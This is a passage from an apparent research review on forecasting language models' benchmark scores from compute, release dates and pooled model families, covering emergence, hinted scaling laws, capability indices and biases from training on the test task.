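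Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3. Its largest model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15.6 trillion tokens. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta first related compute to the loss on correct answers and then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy. Meta also used small models to predict how a large one would perform when trained on different mixtures of text. As Bhagia and colleagues point out, though, Meta's published accuracy forecast covered only one benchmark, the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The finished model scored 96.9% on it. Even a crude forecast for a very large model can't be far off when scores are near the maximum, so this success is weak evidence that the method works on harder tests.

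Bhagia and colleagues aimed to forecast scores on several individual tasks with much less compute. They trained 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They used these to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones together. For the second step, they also used about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models' training, after discarding the first tenth of each run.

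Forecasts for both large models were within two points of the actual scores on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was about four points. The method underestimated the scores on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy because it overestimated the task loss. For those two tests, loss on general web text was a better intermediate measure than the task's own loss. It cut the relative error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion model from 16.9% to 1.4%. But a forecaster has to choose the measure before seeing the actual scores.

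Bhagia and colleagues found a partial warning sign of forecasting error that an evaluator can measure before the large model exists. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's results fluctuated more between its last ten checkpoints. The correlation between fluctuations in loss and errors in predicted accuracy was 0.82.

Studies disagree on whether the one-step or the two-step method is more accurate. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy in one step, directly from parameters and tokens, the average error exceeded 30 points. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods, the one-step method missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attributed the larger misses to errors accumulating across the two steps.

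Differences between the experiments probably explain most of this. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by less than a factor of seven, excluded models that scored near the guessing level, and trained every model in the comparison on 20 tokens per parameter. The OLMo targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, by the 6ND formula, and were trained on far more text per parameter than any ladder model. The one-step method is simpler and seems at least as good for a short extrapolation at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, but the two-step method is better suited to a target with an unusual balance of size and data.

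### The dispute over emergence

Both methods assume that small models show some sign of what a large one will do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues challenged this assumption by collecting tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones do well. They called such abilities emergent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule causes many of these jumps. Suppose a model must produce a five-token answer and gets credit only if every token is correct. If accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70% to 90% across three model sizes, and errors are independent, the score on whole answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy per token improves by 20 points each time, but the score rises by 14 points and then by 42. A rule that gave credit for each correct token would show the improvement from the start.

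*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to each option relative to the others. Suppose that moving to a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 5% to 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. A forecast of the correct answer's probability alone would not predict this error.

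Even the format of a question can make an ability look emergent. Bhagia and colleagues mostly used a format in which the model scores the full text of every option, and results in this format improve across a wide range of model sizes. When the prompt lists the options and the model has to reply with a letter, it shows no ability until it has several billion parameters. An evaluator who used only the letter format would conclude that the smaller models knew almost nothing.

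Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a particular level, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues described some breakthroughs as "stubbornly emergent". Schaeffer's argument is still a good reason to look for a more sensitive measure before deciding that a small model completely lacks an ability.

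A more sensitive measure solves only part of the problem. If a task requires forty correct steps in a row, a model that gets most of them right still fails, and a safety threshold may well concern complete success. If it does, the forecaster has to convert the smooth measure back into the all-or-nothing score, which is the fragile second step of the two-step method.

### How many tasks scale predictably

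Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common irregular trends are. They reanalyzed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text and reported that average performance over many tasks followed loss closely. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted each task separately and counted it as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

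Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met that standard. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell (or the reverse), fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or jumped. The averages in the original study hid this, because irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out. A broad average is therefore easier to forecast than a single dangerous skill.

The trends also depended on details an outsider might not think to check. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection appeared to improve sooner when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, but models trained on another appeared to improve sooner when they measured loss on computer code. They also compared results on ten tasks that their study shared with the DataDecide project. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one project and a clean one in the other, though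 the projects also differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the DataDecide results only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one simple family of curves in one set of experiments, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. A clean sigmoid counted as irregular if it looked like a sudden breakthrough, and the study did not measure how many points off a forecast would be. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that all their data came from two existing projects, which could share unknown biases, and that better methods may overcome the difficulties. They advise establishing that a particular task scales predictably in a particular setting before relying on the trend.

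### When loss is a good guide to ability

A later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*, seems at first to contradict these results. In it, Lourie and colleagues argue that loss fully captures a model's capabilities as long as the pre-training data stay the same. They base this on 2025 work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with equal loss had similar abilities despite differences in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues mostly assume that this holds, but they checked it on a few tasks that small models can manage, such as ARC-Easy, by comparing two designs that differ in where the model rescales its internal signals. Scores from both designs fell on the same curve when plotted against loss.

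The two papers are compatible. If equal loss means equal ability, then each task has a curve relating loss to score, but the score may stay flat for a long way as loss falls and then rise sharply. A developer can use loss alone to choose the better of two designs, but an evaluator needs to know the shape of the curve to predict when a model will pass a threshold.

Lourie and colleagues warn that the correspondence between loss and task scores breaks down when the training text changes. For example, models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on general web text improved normally on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics. An evaluator therefore can't fit the curve from loss to score on public models and assume it applies to a company's model, whose training text is different and usually secret. Even holding the data fixed may not always be enough. *Forecasting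 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

One reason may be that an average loss discards information. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast a model's task scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 words. The network used the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores for the rest. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid based on average loss, even though the sigmoid received the true later losses. The network also did better than versions given only the average probability or no loss information. About 78% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, so its uncertainty estimates were reasonable.

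This is useful for monitoring a large model during training, and the network worked on model families it had not seen before. But it forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, rather than a large model's scores from smaller models. It also requires word-by-word probabilities and scores from checkpoints that companies rarely share.

### Getting a signal from models that nearly always fail

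Krajewski and colleagues discarded models that scored near zero. If most models in a ladder score that low, discarding them can leave too few for a fit. Researchers have tried several ways of keeping them.

One option is to allow more attempts at each problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, gave Pythia models up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. In a backtest, they predicted the largest Pythia model's results from models and checkpoints trained with less compute. For one attempt per problem, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate, so the forecast for a true rate of 5% would be around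 4% or 7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the probability that each model assigns to a worked solution. The relationship between that probability and the pass rate was already stable in models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. However, the final forecasts were not much more accurate than those from the other methods. The forecaster also still has to predict or measure the target model's probability for the solutions.

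van Adrichem and colleagues tested this kind of approach on Delphi. They predicted each model's loss on the worked GSM8K solutions and then used a sigmoid to turn loss into accuracy. When they fitted both steps to the small Delphi models alone, the forecast for the largest one was almost flat at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin had dealt with this by adding stronger models from other developers to the second step, a form of pooling across families. That isn't possible for a model more capable than any public one.

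### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead propose giving the models help. Two small models of different sizes may both fail every problem in a test but differ in how much help they need to solve them. The researchers measure performance at many levels of help, estimate how help trades off against compute, and use that relationship to predict how a large model will perform without help.

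They give hints in three ways, each with an adjustable level H. At H = 0 the test is the original one.

- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. At 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of the solution and has to continue from there.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible.
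- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose every token. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, so a higher H gives the teacher more influence.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions, so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

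Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. Without hints, Delphi models scored near zero until 10^22 FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Bigger models generally outscored smaller ones at each hint level, so the scores with hints also reflected scale.

van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one formula to all the scores:

S(C, H) = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

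In this formula, C is the logarithm of compute (or of the number of parameters, for families without compute figures). σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), U and L are its upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that keeps the score flat until the ability becomes visible. Compute and hints appear in the same sum, so one can substitute for the other. For example, if β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, raising H by 0.5 would help as much as multiplying compute by about 30. After fitting the six constants to the hinted scores, the forecaster sets H to zero and C to the large model's value.

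With logit mixing, a law fitted to Delphi models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points, a thousandfold extrapolation from models that can barely solve any of the problems. A standard sigmoid, fitted to the same models without hints, was 13 points too low. Across nine choices of which small models to include, logit mixing's average error was 3.3 points and its worst was 6.6. These fits used several copies of each small model, trained with different random seeds. With only one seed per budget, the average error was 10.2 points.

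The researchers also tried truncation and masking on commercial-style families that had gone through post-training, including several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 3. They tested the models on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and averaged the forecasts from the two kinds of hint. The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5 on AIME, where the forecasts used only the two smallest models. The standard curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was 3 points off. Across all the families and tests, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

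Truncation and masking change only the prompt, so they work through the ordinary API access that external evaluators commonly have. Logit mixing also requires the model's logits at every step, control over which token comes next, and a good teacher model with the same tokenizer. The forecast within 3 points on Delphi used logit mixing with a Llama model as the teacher, so an evaluator with ordinary API access could not have produced it. Truncation and masking were less dependable on Delphi when used separately. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation, one gave forecasts much too low and the other much too high, although their average did well.

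A hint is useful for forecasting only if a stronger model can make better use of it. van Adrichem and colleagues tested a rule that replaces the model's answer with the correct one some fraction of the time. This raises every score, but two models that both start at zero get identical hinted scores, so the results can't show which is closer to succeeding. They also proved that if a hinted score depends only on the unhinted score, hints can't improve the best possible forecast.

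These results come from a small number of families, and only Delphi was built as a scaling ladder. The main comparison left out cases in which all models scored zero, or all scored above zero, on the original test. The method requires correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems. For a dangerous task, someone would have to write instructions for carrying it out and keep them secure.

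van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hinting on safety evaluations, but they suggest that a hint for a long task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. That could save money as well. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack exercise costs between $3,000 and $5,000 for a leading model. In their experiments on AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked very weak models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts.

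### A danger threshold at 50%

Much can depend on a few low scores. Suppose again that a company has set its threshold for stronger security at 50% on a test of some dangerous skill. Three small models trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP score 2%, 6% and 16%, and the company plans to train one with 10^25. The logits of the three scores are −3.89, −2.75 and −1.66, which lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to 10^25 FLOP gives a score of about 64%, which is above the threshold.

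The first score is the least certain. If the test has 100 questions, a score of 2% means two correct answers, and a model with a true success rate of 1% or 4% could easily get that result. The table shows the forecast in each case, with the other two scores unchanged.

| True score at 10^21 FLOP | Forecast at 10^24 FLOP | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP | Compute at which the line reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
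| 1% | 48% | 80% | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2% | 37% | 64% | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4% | 27% | 44% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A lower score for the smallest model makes the line steeper and so raises the forecast. The planned model could be well past the threshold or slightly short of it, and the compute needed to reach 50% varies by a factor of about 19. Measuring a 2% success rate to within one percentage point would take about 800 questions. Dropping the smallest model gives a forecast of 63%, but the two remaining points aren't enough to check whether a straight line was the right choice.

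The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. The power law that Krajewski and colleagues used matches the original three scores to within about 0.6 of a point. It forecasts 42% at 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the logit line forecasts 64%. Testing the smallest model on more questions would do little to show which forecast is more accurate, because both curves already fit the data.

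The company should therefore have the stronger security ready for the earliest plausible crossing, around 10^24 FLOP, unless it is willing to risk having an inadequately protected model. It shouldn't assume from the 64% forecast that the model will pass the threshold, or delay the security work because of the 42% forecast. It could also train and test a model at 10^24 FLOP before starting the larger run. The three lines in the table predict scores of 27%, 37% and 48% at that scale, far enough apart for a 400-question test to distinguish them.

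## Comparisons across many published families

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, and the families that companies publish often have only three to five sizes, too few for a dependable curve. But there are hundreds of published models, and an observational study pools them across many families instead of training new ones. It uses scores that anyone can collect or measure to look for a pattern that holds across all the families.

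Pooling published families gives a forecaster far more data, and it can include models from companies that disclose almost nothing about their training. But the families differ in training text, post-training and release date as well as size, so a pooled trend mixes the effects of all four. Studies of this kind have been good at predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others, but they are much weaker evidence about what extra compute would do by itself.

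### From a table of scores to a scaling law

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) sets out the method most later work builds on. It uses about 100 models, including a main set of 77 base models (models without instruction training) from 21 families.

Ruan and colleagues began with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each of eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. They compressed the table with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the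 first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. They treat a model's scores on these three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, as measures of its capability.

The next step relates capability to compute, separately for each family f:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is the rate at which the family's capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and ν_f sets its starting level. Within a family, such a line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component (R² > 0.9). Families differ too much from one another for a single curve from compute to score to fit them all. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and Microsoft's Phi-2 each took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, but Pythia scored 26% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and Phi-2 scored 58%.

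The last step converts capability into a score on the task of interest, using the sigmoid σ:

Score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

This formula has no term for model family, so it predicts the same score on the target task for any two models with the same three capability measures. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. A tenfold increase in this compute adds 2.32 to the logit of the score on a set of questions in Persian, and 5.50 on three-digit subtraction. A model that scored 10% on both would rise to about 53% on the Persian questions and 96% on subtraction. When only a few models are spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a curve as steep as the subtraction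 one looks like a sudden jump.

### What the method predicted

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the other 30 models' scores on tasks that included several Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For arithmetic, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that value because too many of the 47 models were already near perfect. Forecasts from the capability measures were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone, even when most of the weaker models scored only slightly above guessing. The method did less well on a task that involves converting words into phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

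They also forecast performance on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence. The forecasts for the strongest models were close, but they covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. When they later withheld a fifth of the models on one collection, the forecasts were somewhat too low. This is encouraging but thin evidence that simple benchmarks can predict more complex abilities.

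The most convincing test came in September 2024, when Ruan and colleagues checked the fitted formulas they had published that May against 20 models released since then. The models came from eight families and included Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts mostly held up. The weakest were for GSM8K when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, though even these were more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

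All of these forecasts need the target model's scores on the standard benchmarks. An evaluator who has those scores for a finished model can use a forecast to avoid an expensive test. If nobody has trained the model yet, the forecaster first has to predict the three capability measures, and the line relating those measures to compute is unknown for a new family until someone has tested its smaller members.

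The method does not require testing many models, however. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. An evaluator with a new test of a dangerous skill could run it on a dozen open models and estimate how the results relate to ordinary benchmarks, although Ruan and colleagues did not try this with dangerous skills. Forecasts from a single family were less reliable. They usually needed at least five models, and even then the forecasts from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's OPT were each good on one task and poor on another.

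### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best on a nearly complete table, and Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores. A table that covers many years has many gaps, because few people test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. The old models would get almost nothing right, and the new models almost everything.

The research group Epoch AI deals with the gaps by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach with researchers at Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI uses it for a public capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

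Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (not its compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 extra index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 extra points for the same improvement.

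The formula can connect models that have never taken the same test. As an invented example, suppose all three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 73% | 12% |
| C | not tested | not tested | 50% |

Model A's score of 88% on the easy benchmark has a logit of 2, so the model is 20 points above that benchmark. Its score of 27% on the medium benchmark has a logit of −1, so it is 10 points below that one. If we set the easy benchmark at 100, model A is at 120 and the medium benchmark is at 130. Model B scores 73% on the medium benchmark, which puts it at 140, and 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark at 160. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is also at 160. Model A is therefore 40 points below model C, even though they have no test in common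 and no model took both the easy and the hard benchmark. From this gap, we would expect A to score about 2% on the hard benchmark.

In practice the slopes are also unknown and the scores are noisy, so the calculation needs many more overlaps. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a margin of error for each, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so the index can include models from companies that disclose little, but forecasters have to add compute or dates separately.

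Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. In a backtest, they extended the trend among leading models from September 2024, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a date that would make forecasting hard. Models trained to reason at length before answering arrived just after it, so the earlier trend did not include them.

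A single number can't capture every difference between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, but they did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, which seriously limits the index's use for forecasting a single dangerous skill. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four, one of them for agent tasks.

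The size of an index point is also open to dispute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The intervals come from the choice of formula. Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by converting index values back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, or into another measure such as the length of task that a model can complete. (Anthropic maintains its own version of the index.)

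### Forecasting agents from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting the best models of the near future, which have no scores yet and often no published compute figures. Each method starts from either compute or release date. Two are one-step methods, and four are two-step methods that go through a general measure of capability instead of a loss. That measure is either the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers and models gain or lose points as chess players do.

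They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups and used each method to forecast each later group from all the groups before it. The table gives the root mean square error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
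| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step comparisons, probably because it also reflects improvements in training methods. That does not make it a cause of progress, and the trend could fail if companies slowed their spending or changed their methods. The evidence is also limited because few of the 38 models were among the leading ones when they came out, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

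To forecast agents' benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then scores from those ratings, because both the dates and the ratings are public for almost every leading model. They forecast that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, and 87% with the best publicly known tools and prompts. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

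Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The higher forecast was about six points above that, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they didn't account for reasoning models. Anthropic's score doesn't test the lower forecast, which assumed much simpler tools.

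The gap between the two forecasts shows how much a score depends on the test set-up. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems. Another group's system, built around the same model, solved 62.2%. When a study pools scores from different set-ups, better tools can look like a better model. Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast has this weakness because it combines their own results with those on public leaderboards. The lower forecast uses one set-up for all 17 models tested.

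### The best score at a given compute

Most scaling laws describe a typical model. A safety evaluator may care more about the best result anyone could get from a given amount of compute, since developers and users will keep trying to improve a model after its initial training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this upper boundary from about 5,000 models with existing scores and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. They fitted a sigmoid meant to have 98% of scores below it, rather than using the highest score at each level of compute, because freak results are common. To do this, they penalised the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a score as for being a point above one.

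At 10^24 FLOP of initial training, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following; 54% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Untuned base models were close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where later training makes more difference.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how long such a boundary lasts. They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a boundary to each of the first three, and checked it against the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many new models were above it. The old boundaries also mostly held for newer models, released up to March 2026, except on MATH, where the best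 scores had risen mainly among the models with the most compute.

In a separate analysis by parameter count, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. An evaluator who had concluded from the early mathematics results that models of this size were harmless would have been wrong.

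The stability on the other benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the last three periods were only three months long. Zhang and colleagues also checked each boundary only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so these tests show whether the boundary holds over time, not whether it can predict the performance of larger models. A boundary that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 percentage points in the next period, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The boundary also describes only the training methods in the sample. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a family with an unusually good recipe and few members could consistently score above it.

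### Why a pooled trend can mislead

**Compute figures are often estimates.** Ruan and colleagues calculated training compute as 6ND, using the parameter counts (N) and token counts (D) they could find. They left out instruction training and had no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude. The estimate can also miss compute that someone else used. Phi-2 looks extraordinarily efficient partly because its total omits the compute other models used to generate some of its training data. If a compute figure is half the true value, the forecast on the Persian questions can fall from 50% to 33%.

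**Published models are a selected sample.** Companies rarely release their failures, and they choose which scores to announce. Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. Missing data isn't random either. According to a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are scarce for recent closed models, and small models have patchier scores because leading models take priority. The sample can also be smaller than it looks, because many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few base models and share their strengths and errors.

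**Families differ in more than scale.** Suppose an older family scores 40 and 45 on an index at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and a newer family with better methods scores 65 and 70 at 10^24 and 10^25. Within each family, ten times the compute adds 5 points. A line fitted to all four models rises 11 points per tenfold increase, because the newer family has both more compute and better methods. Extending the pooled line to 10^26 FLOP gives about 83, but extending the newer family's own trend gives 75.

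Ruan and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this error by fitting a separate line to each family. Ho and colleagues take a similar approach to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They estimate the effect of compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models and attribute the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but with so few controlled families, the result depends heavily on which one they use. It is fourfold with only Llama 2 and twentyfold with only Llama 3.1, and they could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

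### Training on the test task

Families can also differ in how well their training prepares them for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, where a developer trains a model on the benchmark's actual questions. A developer can legitimately include many other multiple-choice questions in the training text, or choose the text by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. Its model will then have an advantage over one that has rarely seen a multiple-choice question.

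One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report training on data that resembles benchmark tasks. At equal training compute, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap between the groups became small and statistically insignificant.

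Other experiments support their explanation over the possibility that this much practice hides any difference between models. When they gave only some of the older models extra practice, those models gained an advantage much like that of the newer ones. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual full-text format, which Bhagia and colleagues mostly used, but a large gap appeared when the researchers put the same questions into the letter format. Leaked answers can't easily explain that gap, because the questions were the same in both formats. On MMLU, switching from the letter format to full text made the gap disappear.

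These results bear on the central idea in Ruan and colleagues' method, that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason for these apparent differences. Before the extra training on the test task, Qwen1.5 looked much better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored near chance on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends. The apparent improvement in performance per unit of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

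A capability index can spread the effect to models that had no such training. In the invented example above, suppose practice with the format raised model B's score on the medium benchmark from 73% to 88% but did nothing for its score on the hard one. Model B would rise from 140 to 150, and the hard benchmark and model C would then both rise from 160 to 170, although nothing about C had changed. The real index has many more overlaps, so one inflated score distorts it less, but widespread training of this kind would still distort it. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

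At least some of this progress is real. A model that has practised mathematics problems can solve more of them, and for many users that is what matters. The study covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from before the spread of reasoning models, so it can't show how much of the later progress has the same cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower problem in newer models. They checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME mathematics competition questions came out did better on those questions than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict, and found a small difference that could easily be chance.

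Giving every model the same practice also helps forecasting. Without practice, scores on MMLU began to rise above guessing at around 10^22 FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at around 6 × 10^20, so models with less than a tenth of the compute could contribute to a forecast. The adjusted score may also be the better measure of risk from an open-weight model, since a malicious user could train the model further on the dangerous task. But the adjustment requires permission to train the model and, like hinting, suitable examples of the dangerous task.

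### Holding out families and later models

Analysts usually answer these criticisms by testing the forecasts on models left out of the fit. If they choose those models at random, most will come from families that still have other models in the fit. A mid-sized model is easy to predict from a smaller and a larger one trained on the same text, so a low error reveals little about how well the method would predict models from a company with none in the fit.

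Withholding the larger models, as Ruan and colleagues did in their main tests, is a harder test, but the fit still includes smaller models from many of the same families. Withholding whole families, or everything released after a certain date, is more informative. Ruan and colleagues did this when they forecast the eight later families, though several of these were successors to families they had already used. Zhang and colleagues went further by separating new models built on familiar base models from entirely new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

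These tests can reveal a family that breaks the pattern, but not a bias that all the families share. If every developer trains its models on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster may predict a new family's multiple-choice scores perfectly and still overestimate its abilities. Changing the test format or giving all the models equal practice is a better check. An accurate forecast for a new family also doesn't show what would happen if its developer multiplied the compute by ten and changed nothing else. Finding out requires training models with a single recipe.

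Testing on later models also cannot give advance warning of a new training method, because the evidence appears only after companies release models that use it. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to estimate how quickly their index would then detect a change in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed.

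## How risky behaviour changes with model size

Most of the tests described so far measure capability, or what a model can do when asked. Many risks also depend on tendency, or what a model usually does when it could do something else. A model may have the knowledge to correct a popular myth and still repeat it, or be able to write harmful instructions and yet refuse. Capability generally rises with scale, but researchers have found some tendencies that rise with model size, some that fall, and some that reverse direction as models grow.

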